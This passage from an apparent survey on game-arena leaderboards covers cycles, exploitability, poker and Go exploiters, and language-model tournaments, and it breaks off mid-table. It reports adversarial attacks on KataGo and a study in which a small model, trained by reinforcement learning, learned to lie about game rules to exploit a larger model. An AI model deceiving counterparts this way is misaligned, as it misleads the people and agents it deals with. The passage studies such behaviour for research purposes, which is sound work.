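Whether cycles affect the top of a leaderboard depends on the skill level at which they occur. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that in games people enjoy, cycles are most common at intermediate skill levels. If all the strategies for a game were arranged from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, with the width at each level showing the amount of cycling, the shape would be narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrow again near perfect play.

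Some games provably contain long cycles. Suppose each player can send the other *n* bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Then, for any table of results among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down), there are strategies that produce it. Each strategy opens with moves that encode its own number, reads the opponent's number from the replies, looks up the required result and plays to bring it about. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough to produce any table of results among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

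Such strategies lose games on purpose, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to play them. The proof neither limits cycles among agents that all try to win nor shows that such cycles are common. The researchers hypothesised that cycles become less common near the top skill level, and tested this by experiment.

The experiments used about 1,000 agents for each of eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. These agents were search programs that looked different distances ahead, along with some that tried to lose. The ninth game was StarCraft II, with 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

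To measure cycling, the researchers found a Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix, grouped the agents in it into a cluster, removed them and repeated this with the remaining agents. In a pool with a strict order, each cluster holds one agent. A, B, C and X would all fall into the same cluster. In all nine games, the largest clusters contained agents of medium strength.

Several things limit how far this carries over to arenas:

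- The board games were tiny, and the agents were variations on a few search algorithms.
- The StarCraft agents came from a process that trained new agents to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the shape may describe that process more than the game.
- Random errors added to a table with a strict order also produced large clusters, so noisy results can look like cycles.

The pattern also failed in two games that game theorists devised for study. In Colonel Blotto, the clusters kept growing towards the top. Renaming the battlefields doesn't change the game, so any fixed division of troops has a counter, and a good player has to vary the division. Three-card Kuhn poker looked similar. Both tests used strategies that never randomise, and an agent that randomises well could avoid some of these cycles. Still, MindGames ran Colonel Blotto and Kaggle runs poker, and the account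 gives no reason to expect fewer cycles among the leaders in such games.

### Cycles in human games

Chess offers far more data. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) draws on over a billion human games from two online servers. It found the same shape in every year examined, with the most cycling at ratings between 1300 and 1700, where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar peak at middling ratings in Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

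In both studies, however, an "agent" was a band of ratings, which averages over many people and so hides one player's trouble with a particular opponent. Where two bands in the chess data had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which can't create a cycle by itself. If the gaps were mostly at very high and very low ratings, where players are scarce, filling them could account for some of the narrowing at both ends.

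Bertrand and colleagues instead studied individual players, using 4.7 million games from Lichess, one of the same servers, each involving a player rated at least 2400. Among pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, the largest component of the decomposition was fully transitive. That agrees with the spinning top, since these players are near the upper end, though smaller components could still contain cycles. They found StarCraft II less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

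Tennis has a well-known cycle. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (Clegg and Cartlidge, 2025) reports that Nadal won 24 of 40 matches against Federer, Federer won 19 of 21 against Davydenko, and Davydenko won 6 of 11 against Nadal. From the first two records, Elo's rule would give Nadal a 93% chance of beating Davydenko. That is clearly too high, but the cycle itself may be luck. A player with only a 40% chance in each of eleven matches would win six or more about a quarter of the time.

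Across the professional tennis tours, Clegg and Cartlidge found cycles in 13.9% of groups of three women and 12.4% of groups of three men, about half the rate that coin flips would give. Some of these cycles must be due to chance. To test whether they carried any information, the researchers trained a neural network on the record of who had beaten whom. The network alone predicted no better than a version of Elo, but combining the two gave significantly better predictions than Elo alone, and the gain may have been larger for matches between players involved in cycles. Head-to-head records therefore seem to contain information that a single rating misses, but the effect in tennis is small.

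### Why a pool without cycles can still be exploitable

If a pool contains a cycle, then under any rating method at least one agent loses on average to another with the same or a lower rating, because the highest-rated member of the cycle loses to some other member. Each member also has a within-pool exploitability above zero, since some opponent beats it on average. That exploitability may be trivial. If every win rate in the cycle is 51%, and a win scores 1 point and a loss −1, each member loses an average of only 0.02 points per game to the agent that beats it.

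Agents can be exploitable even when there are no cycles among them, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose four agents never play paper. They play rock in 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of rounds, and scissors otherwise. Of any two, the agent that plays more rock wins on average, by a margin equal to the difference between their shares of rock.

| Share of rock | Average in this pool | Within-pool exploitability | Exploitability |
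|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | +0.17 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 50% | −0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25% | −0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

These four agents form no cycle, and the ranking agrees with every head-to-head result. If a draw counts as half a win, a Bradley-Terry fit predicts all six average scores to within three percentage points, so the usual checks on a rating system would reveal almost no problems. But all four agents are exploitable, and the leader is the most exploitable, even though no other agent in the pool beats it.

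The results can't show this because no agent in the pool plays paper, as was the case for always-rock after the paper player left the pool of eleven. An agent that always played paper would beat the top two agents and lose to the last, so adding it would create the pool's first cycle.

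## What language-model arenas show when results are split by opponent, game and role

The earlier examples used pools of a few invented agents. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) reports a tournament of ten real language models, with results split by game, role and opponent strength. The pool consists of three OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and seven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. None is a current frontier model.

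The schedule avoids the uneven pairings that distort many arenas. Every model plays every game in every role and meets each of the other nine about equally often. In games between two teams, one model plays every seat on a team, and no model plays against itself. The tournament consisted of 4,588 episodes across 22 games. Four reward cooperation or coordination, so the researchers rated the models on the other 18, using a Bradley-Terry fit with an average rating of 1000. GPT-5-mini came first with 1122 and Qwen3-1.7B last with 922.

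### The last-placed model wins three games

Qwen3-1.7B ranks first in three of the 18 games, including the Minority Game, where players try to pick the less popular option, and Sheriff, where merchants declare their goods and may bribe an inspector. In Sheriff, Qwen3-1.7B almost never smuggles, and as the inspector it opens 84% of the bags that come with a bribe. GPT-5-mini opens only 20% and usually takes the bribe. But a smuggler who gets through gains about five gold relative to the inspector, and the game ranks players by gold.

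Qwen3-1.7B succeeds in the third game, Insider, partly because it plays badly. In this game, a group has to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions and then work out which member knew the word from the start. Qwen3-1.7B's questions are so poor that the insider usually has to name the word, which reveals who the insider is. In games where somebody finds the word, Qwen3-1.7B's teams catch the insider 76% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini's teams, which ask better questions.

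The leader's clearest weakness is in Bargaining. Two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens, over ten rounds. If one rejects a proposal, neither gets anything for that round. Whoever has more tokens at the end wins, so accepting four tokens puts a player two further behind, while rejecting the offer leaves the gap unchanged. GPT-5-mini accepts 81% of the offers that give it less than half and wins 56% of its games. GPT-4o accepts 22% and wins 76%.

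A very simple opponent could exploit this habit by always proposing six tokens for itself and four for the other player, and rejecting any proposal that gives it less than five. This opponent can never fall behind, so it can't lose, and it wins if the other player accepts any of its five proposals. If GPT-5-mini accepted each proposal with 81% probability, it would lose practically every game. GPT-4o, at 22%, would lose about 71% of games and draw the rest. The real acceptance rates might differ, since a model could respond differently when the same low offer is repeated. But the game is a draw under perfect play, so on these figures GPT-5-mini is close to maximally exploitable, even though it won this game more than half the time.

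Bargaining barely affects the overall rating. The fit compares agents in pairs, so an episode of Bargaining gives each model one result, while an episode of Werewolves, with two werewolves against four villagers, gives each model eight. Bargaining therefore accounts for 54 of GPT-5-mini's 3,702 results, or 1.5%. If the model had lost all 54 games, its average score of 68% would have fallen by about one percentage point.

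Six games with hidden roles, such as Werewolves, supply nearly half of the results. A ranking based on those six alone has a rank correlation of 0.96 with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the two economic games, Bargaining and a card-trading game called Bohnanza, the correlation is 0.04. A ranking based on only two games is noisy, but He and colleagues estimate that noise alone would lower the correlation only to about 0.82.

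### Skill scores average the results again

Grouping games by skill might seem to solve this problem. TextArena tags each game with up to five of ten skills, such as bluffing or persuasion, and gives each tag a weight. Guertler and colleagues define a model's score for a skill as the weighted average of its scores in the relevant games:

score for skill *k* = Σ *w*(*g*, *k*) × *r*(*g*) / Σ *w*(*g*, *k*)

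The sums run over games, *r*(*g*) is the model's score in game *g*, and *w*(*g*, *k*) is the weight of skill *k* in that game.

Each *r*(*g*) averages over the opponents the model met in that game, and the skill score then averages over games. Suppose, for simplicity, that the scores were average results and that five games counted equally towards a skill. If one opponent accounted for a tenth of the model's matches in one of those games and won them all, it would lower the skill score by at most two percentage points.

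He and colleagues also computed ratings by skill. GPT-5-mini leads the negotiation rating by 104 points, even though it accepts most bad offers. Bargaining is one of the five games in that rating but supplies only about 5% of the results. GPT-5-mini also leads the economic-games rating, because it is by far the best at Bohnanza. GPT-4o, which does much better at Bargaining, is below average in both ratings.

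### Different ratings for the two sides of a game

In hidden-role games, a majority tries to identify a secret minority. He et al. rated each model separately on each side. The two ratings differed by more than 100 points in 37 of the 60 combinations of model and game, and the median difference was 190 points.

The contrast is sharpest in Resistance, where players choose teams for missions and hidden Spies try to sabotage them. GPT-5-mini has the best rating of any model on the Resistance side, 1296, nearly 700 points above Qwen2.5-3B's 603. As a Spy, GPT-5-mini is rated only 1076, close to Qwen2.5-3B's 1050. If an opponent can choose which side a model plays, only the model's weaker rating matters.

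Some of these differences come from the rules of the game. In Chameleon, one player has to bluff about a secret word that the others know, and that player has a 200-point advantage even when everyone moves at random. Resistance is balanced under random play, so the differences there come from the models.

When a game's roles differ, an arena also loses information by leaving out games between copies of the same model, because a copy can be an especially difficult opponent for one of the roles. In a symmetric game nothing is lost, since a model can only break even on average against its copy. GPT-5-mini won 89% of its tournament games as the werewolves, all against other models' villagers, but only 37% when it played both sides.

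The tournament result is also based on very few games per opponent. GPT-5-mini's werewolves played three games against each of the other models and lost three of the 27 in total. All three losses could have been to the same opponent.

### How much the opponents matter within one pool

Evidence from the same tournament also supports the overall rating. He and colleagues divided each model's opponents into those rated more than 30 points above it, those within 30 points and those more than 30 points below. Some models had no opponents in one or two of the groups, which left 25 combinations of model and group. In 21 of these, the model's score was within two percentage points of what the ratings predicted.

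A second test recalculated each model's rating using only its results against the top three models, then only the middle four, then only the bottom three. The rating changed by 8 points on average.

In the four-agent pool from the earlier example, the first test would have shown that A beats X far less often than the ratings predict. No such gap appears between the groups in this tournament, so a model's overall rating would have been much the same if it had played more of the strong models or more of the weak ones.

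But the tests say less about individual opponents, for several reasons:

- All nine of GPT-5-mini's opponents are in its "weaker" group. The group therefore covers its total score, which a Bradley-Terry fit reproduces almost by construction, so the first test can't reveal a problem with the leader.
- Good and bad results against different opponents can cancel out within a group. The two largest errors, of four points each, occurred where the group contained a single opponent: GPT-4o did worse than predicted against GPT-5-mini, and Gemma3-4B did worse than predicted against last-placed Qwen3-1.7B. Two other groups with a single opponent were within a point of the prediction.
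- Both tests combine all 18 games. A model could lose to one opponent in Bargaining and make up for it elsewhere.

The models played too few games to split the results by opponent and game together. In most games, each pair of models met only six times. If all the models were equally good and no game ended in a draw, one such series in 32 would end 6–0 by chance, or about 14 of the 450 series in the two-player and two-team games.

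The more basic limit is that all the opponents came from the pool. None of the groups would include an opponent trained to beat GPT-5-mini or the simple bargaining opponent described above. The tests show only that a model's rating depends little on which of these ten models it plays.

### Rating points from other players' errors

A model can also gain rating points when other players fail to make a legal move. This happened often in the MindGames competition, which used four games. *MINDGAMES* audits these errors. The figures below are for the final stage.

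| Game | What the program does after an invalid move | Games with at least one recorded error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (three players) | Changes the move to "cooperate" | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | Allows one retry, then ends the game as a loss | 8.5% |
| Codenames | Ends the game as a loss if a clue is illegal | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Allows one retry of a vote, then eliminates the player; corrects invalid doctor and detective moves | 50.3% |

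The zero for the prisoner's dilemma is partly due to the rules. A player who defects against a cooperator scores five points and the cooperator scores none. An agent that fails to give a valid answer therefore still helps an opponent who defects, but the error count doesn't show it.

In Secret Mafia, two of the six players secretly belong to the Mafia. The other four are a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers. Each night the Mafia choose a victim, and each day everyone discusses and votes on whom to eliminate. The Mafia win once they are at least as numerous as the others. Invalid votes can decide a game like this:

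1. On the first night, the Mafia kill one player, which leaves two Mafia members against three others.
2. In the first daytime vote, one of the three gives an answer that doesn't name a valid target. The program lets it try again.
3. The second answer is also invalid, so the program eliminates that player. There are now two players on each side, and the Mafia win.
4. TrueSkill raises the ratings of both Mafia agents, just as if they had persuaded the others to vote out an innocent player.

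Errors can help the other side too. If a Mafia member fails to vote correctly, the villagers have only one Mafia member left to find.

The highest-rated Secret Mafia agent in the division for small models, from the team RLGaming, made errors in 4 of its 130 games. Other players made errors in 129 of those games, and in 61 games another player's error ended the game. The RLGaming agent won about 95 games, and up to 61 of those wins could have come from such endings. A few agents made many of these errors. The fifth-ranked agent made errors in 111 of its 132 games, and the others could rarely avoid playing with it because the division had only seven ranked agents and each game had six seats.

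Games that ended because of an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the normal 8 to 12, which left little time for deception or detective work. *MINDGAMES* proposes a rule of thumb that if more than about 30% of games contain an error, and games that end early typically last less than half the normal length, the ranking mainly measures how well agents survive other players' failures. By this standard, the Secret Mafia ranking is weak evidence of how an agent would do against a competent opponent.

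Forfeits seem to distort the Colonel Blotto results much less, and the top three agents in the small-model division never forfeited a game. Forfeits still distort the results lower in the ranking. The fourth-placed agent, from the team Corleone, won about 73 of its 183 games, but its opponents forfeited 71 of them, so it won only about two of the other 112.

All of those forfeits came from the last-placed agent, which lost 77 of its 79 games through invalid moves. It played Corleone's agent at least 71 times and the division's leader at most three times, so agents faced very different mixes of opponents. TrueSkill partly corrected for this, and Corleone's agent had a rating of 17.4, far below the third-placed agent's 29.8.

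Win rate and TrueSkill can also rank agents differently. In Secret Mafia, the winner of the unlimited-size division won 82.7% of its games and had a TrueSkill mean of 13.9, while RLGaming's small-model agent won 73.1% and had a mean of 27.2. The two divisions had different opponents, so we can't tell from either measure which agent is better. Even within the unlimited division, an agent that won 77.4% of its games came eighth with a mean of −0.1, while one that won 66.0% came third with 4.7. Each of those two means has an uncertainty of nearly three points, so the order of the two agents isn't firmly established.

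A Secret Mafia rating also averages over unequal roles, because most agents win more often as Mafia. One team reported that an early version of its agent won 52% of its games overall, but only 16% on the villagers' side and at least 88% as Mafia. Later versions raised the villagers' win rate to 60%, which accounted for most of the improvement in the average.

The organisers recommend reporting results by role and showing error rates next to the ratings. They have also released a fixed set of reference opponents that make relatively few errors.

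### A stable ranking over 50 games

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) describe a tournament played on 50 new two-player betting games, which they created with a generator so that no model could have memorised them. Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, and each pair of models swapped seats for a second deal with the same random seed. Invalid moves were rare, and even for the worst model the program substituted a random move only 0.33% of the time.

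The rating uses the size of each win. If *y* is the number of chips that model *i* gains minus the number that model *j* gains, the fit assumes

*y* = *α*(*i*) − *α*(*j*) + random error

where *α* is a model's strength in chips per game. The strengths range from +0.72 for GPT-6 Astra to −2.56 for Llama 3.3 70B. When Shadarevian and colleagues refitted the ratings using only wins and losses, as most arenas do, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the original.

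The ranking by chips hardly depends on which games the arena includes. When the researchers removed each of the 50 games in turn and refitted the ratings, each removal reversed the order of at most 4 of the 66 pairs of models. Rankings from random sets of 12 games had a median correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking.

The higher-ranked model also won more chips in 41 of the 47 pairs that played each other. None of the six exceptions was statistically significant, so the tournament gives no clear example of a model that loses to a lower-ranked one. But the other 19 pairs never met, because the three newest models played only three to five opponents each.

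Results in individual games vary much more. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the variance in each model's relative strength from game to game was 34% as large as the variance in average strength between models. Without Llama 3.3 70B, whose very low average dominates the comparison, the figure was 65%, though with an interval of 14% to 131%. The gap between the best and worst models also depended on the choice of games. It was 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.6 over the eight hardest, partly because the stakes were higher.

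A ranking can be this stable because the differences between games average out. Removing one game barely changes the average, even if a model has a serious weakness in that game.

### What happens when a model knows its opponent's strategy

Some of the generated games are small enough to solve exactly, which allows a comparison with perfect play. Shadarevian and colleagues computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against them. The five frontier models broke even, within sampling error, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

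A model can break even against an equilibrium strategy and still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock breaks even on average against a player who picks at random, but loses every round to one who always plays paper. The models tended not to randomise as an equilibrium strategy would, and the strongest one almost always gave the same answer in the same situation.

The researchers therefore also calculated how much a best response could gain from a model's moves, assuming equilibrium play for its other moves. The gain was only about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest. This is evidence of low exploitability in the solved games, but an opponent might gain more by exploiting several predictable moves together. Most of the hardest games were also too large to solve.

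Another experiment tested how well language models can exploit an opponent. Three models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and a program played those strategies exactly as written. Other models then played against them, with or without a description of the strategy. For five games, the researchers could compute the best and worst possible responses, and they scored each model from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

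| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. With the description, the two stronger models exploited the strategies almost perfectly without special training. Disclosing the strategies added an average of 0.72 chips per game over all 20 games, about as much as GPT-6 Astra's lead over an average model in the tournament.

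In the tournament itself, models couldn't gain that advantage because they weren't told which model they were playing and kept no memory from one deal to the next. The tournament's results show how the models do against opponents that can't study them.

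## Evidence that highly ranked agents lose to opponents built to beat them

An exploiter is an agent built or trained to beat one particular agent, regardless of its results against others. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper obviously exploits an agent that always plays rock. For strong agents in complicated games, researchers have to compute or train an exploiter. They have done this most thoroughly in poker, where the same programs have both tournament results and measured exploitability.

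### The 2010 poker competition

Two-player limit Texas hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, even though the rules fix the size of every bet. The standard way to find a best response to a fixed agent visits each state once, which would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues sped this up by working through the public events of the game, meaning the bets and the face-up cards, and calculating values for all the private hands together at each point. This works because the agent can't see its opponent's cards, so the way it bets with a given hand doesn't depend on what the opponent holds. With some further savings, the calculation took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

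They applied it to seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the developers' help. The figures are in milliblinds per game. A game is one deal, and a milliblind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets made before the deal. Professionals aim to win at least 50 milliblinds per game, and a player who always folds loses 750.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
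|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper ranked first, and none of the other six programs beat it, so its exploitability within this pool is zero, apart from sampling error. A best response, however, would win 300 milliblinds per game from it, six times what a professional aims to win. Hyperborean.IRO was less than half as exploitable, but it lost narrowly to Rockhopper.

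PULPO won the competition's bankroll event, in which the goal is to win as much as possible from all the other competitors, yet it was the second most exploitable of the seven programs. The other six were designed to approximate an equilibrium. PULPO never randomised, and its strategy gave up some worst-case performance for larger wins against weak opponents. Always-rock also led the pool of eleven through large wins against weak opponents, despite its poor worst case.

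Playing to beat weak opponents does not always make an agent more exploitable, though. Johanson and colleagues also measured strategies from Polaris, a program that played against people in 2008. Its developers computed one aggressive strategy for a version of poker in which winning pays 7% extra. In ordinary poker, that strategy's exploitability was 227, slightly below the 235 of the strategy they computed without the bonus.

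Tournament results do give some information about exploitability. The two programs that lost most heavily to Rockhopper were both more exploitable than it was, and the University of Alberta's entries became steadily less exploitable between 2007 and 2010. But differences of a few milliblinds between the leaders' tournament results were a poor guide to their worst-case losses, which differed by hundreds of milliblinds.

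One reason is that full poker was too large to solve, so developers grouped similar hands together, computed a near-equilibrium for this smaller game and used it in the real one. Johanson and colleagues tracked two programs through this computation. The programs' exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in real poker it fell at first and then slowly rose. An opponent that used the same simplification would have missed the growing weakness.

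### Local Best Response

In no-limit poker, players choose how much to bet, and the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game of that size. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, instead built a simple exploiter called Local Best Response. It needs to know how likely the target is to take each action with each hand it could hold. A turn works like this:

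1. **Estimate the target's hand.** At the start, every pair of cards that the target could hold is equally likely. Each time the target acts, Local Best Response multiplies the probability of each hand by the target's probability of taking that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to one.
2. **Value a call.** It deals out every possible combination of remaining cards to find *w*, its probability of winning if nobody bets again. If the pot holds *P* chips and calling costs *C*, a call is worth *wP* − (1 − *w*)*C*.
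3. **Value each bet.** For a bet of *b* chips, it finds *f*, the probability that the target folds, and *w*′, its own probability of winning against the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth *fP* + (1 − *f*) × (*w*′(*P* + *b*) − (1 − *w*′)(*C* + *b*)).
4. **Choose.** It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is above zero.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, staying in costs nothing and *w* is 40%. Checking is then worth 40 chips. If a bet of 100 makes the target fold 60% of the time and *w*′ is 25%, the bet is worth 60 + 0.4 × (50 − 75) = 50 chips. Local Best Response therefore bets with a hand that will probably lose, because the target folds too often.

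This exploiter looks one action ahead and assumes the betting then stops, whereas a true best response would plan the whole hand. No legal strategy can win more on average than a best response, so the exploiter's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error.

In the 2016 competition, the top three programs beat one another by less than 24 milliblinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-place programs, Slumbot and Act1, along with two earlier programs from the University of Alberta. The table shows how much Local Best Response won against each program, in milliblinds per hand.

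| Target | Fold or call only | Also pot-sized and all-in bets | 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

The exploiter beat every program by at least eight times the win rate a professional aims for, even when it never bet. With its best settings, it won more than 3,180 milliblinds per hand from each program, at 97.5% confidence. The programs would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Their loss to the exploiter is more than 130 times the largest margin between the top three programs in the competition.

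Slumbot had beaten Act1 in their match, but Local Best Response won less from Act1 than from Slumbot. These winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability, so Act1 could still be the more exploitable program. The competition's winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not tested, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its developers had simplified its strategy to fit a limit on disk space.

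Most of the losses came from grouping similar hands together. An opponent could win thousands of milliblinds per hand using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs had nearly always prepared for, and unusual bet sizes added less.

The exploiter also had to delay betting to do well. In the last two columns of the table, Lisý and Bowling made it check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds. When it could use all 56 bet sizes from the start, it bet too early and won only 574 from Hyperborean 2014, compared with 4,675 with the restriction.

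A weak exploiter can make an exploitable program look safe. Lisý and Bowling tested another program that distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. Local Best Response lost 536 milliblinds per hand when limited to the same sizes, although an exact best response with those sizes would have won 90. When Local Best Response could use 56 sizes, it won 2,403 milliblinds per hand.

The same uncertainty affects the most encouraging result in no-limit poker. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that works out its strategy afresh at each decision, using its actual cards and pot, instead of looking up a similar situation in a simplified game. The program beat a group of 33 professionals by 492 milliblinds per game over 44,852 games. Local Best Response lost more than 350 milliblinds per game to it. Moravčík and colleagues note that either DeepStack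 is much less exploitable than its predecessors or finding its weaknesses takes an exploiter that looks further ahead.

### The attack on KataGo

Go is a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the attack began, learned mainly by playing against itself. It uses a neural network and searches through possible sequences of moves. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

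In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an exploiter against a frozen copy of KataGo. The exploiter started with a random network and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The exploiter first played early versions of KataGo that did not search, then moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

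The first exploiter tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second exploiter against the patched program, which found a different weakness. This exploiter also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits.

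The second exploiter gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but even at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the exploiter won 36 of 50 games.

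Human amateurs beat this exploiter because it plays ordinary Go badly. The results form a cycle in which the exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the exploiter. Wang and colleagues looked for such a cycle because it distinguishes an exploiter from an opponent that is simply stronger. The spinning-top account predicts few cycles among the best players, but this cycle links the best program to a very weak one. An arena that favours close matches would seldom pair KataGo with the exploiter.

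Ordinary play had not revealed the weakness either. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for practice and game analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it in this way.

### Defences against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further, and it used a variation on the ring attack to win 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

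Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest exploiter, then trained the exploiter against the updated KataGo. They also built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the network type caused the weakness. New exploiters beat all the defended programs.

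| Defended program | New exploiter's win rate | Program's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 81% | 512 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 65,536 visits |
| Vision-transformer program | 78% | 65,536 visits |

The 91% result came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The other exploiters all used versions of the ring attack. Human players find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one often failed against the next.

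The defences did make attacks harder. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* reports that the version from the nine rounds beat all eight exploiters it had trained against. The exploiter that beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits was trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train that version, but it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. A different exploiter won 42% at 65,536 visits, but training it took 26% of the version's training compute. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the organisation FAR.AI, reports that the exploiter's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits.

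Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding a new one, and that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. Their tests cover KataGo networks up to May 2024. But in each test, the program's success against an old exploiter was poor evidence of how it would do against a new one.

### A small language model that exploits a larger one

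Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained exploiters for language models in a negotiation game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both propose how many coins to take. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. Both players see the hands and proposals before the next round.

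If the coins always go to the player who values them more, each player averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five and averages 27.5 points. A player who cooperates with a greedy opponent can average even less.

Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters and was set to low reasoning effort. They rewarded the smaller model only for its own points. After about 50 training steps, it began to exploit the larger model, and the gap in their scores kept widening. The result is an average over three training runs.

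The small model learned to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In an example printed in the paper, it spent its reasoning on arithmetic and did not consider whether its opponent was deceiving it. If GPT-OSS-120B asks for no coins and the small model takes all ten, the small model gains 10 points and GPT-OSS-120B gives up 100.

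The researchers saw the same pattern against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, after about 150 steps. That experiment had only one training run because calls to the commercial model were slow and expensive.

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment were much harder to exploit. During training, the method reinforces moves that help the other player if the agent's own recent results have been good, and discourages such moves if they have been bad. Most of these agents cooperate with opponents who cooperate and punish those who don't. When Piche and colleagues trained new exploiters against fixed copies of the agents, the exploiters couldn't get ahead and learned to cooperate instead.

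The protection was only partial. Against greedy agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 26.2 points and their opponents 30.0. Agents trained to maximise the two players' combined score did far worse, averaging 17.5 points to their opponents' 50.6. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment training runs produced greedy agents instead of cooperative ones.

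Trust-and-Split isn't zero-sum, so these scores don't measure exploitability in the strict sense. The experiment didn't rank agents, and more reasoning might have been enough to expose a false claim about rock-paper-scissors. The experiment does show that a much smaller model can learn to beat a larger one by training against it alone.

### Predictable choices in matching pennies

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six newer models in a game where a player has to be unpredictable. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right at the same time. The table gives their prizes as multiples of a base amount, with Row's first.

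| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

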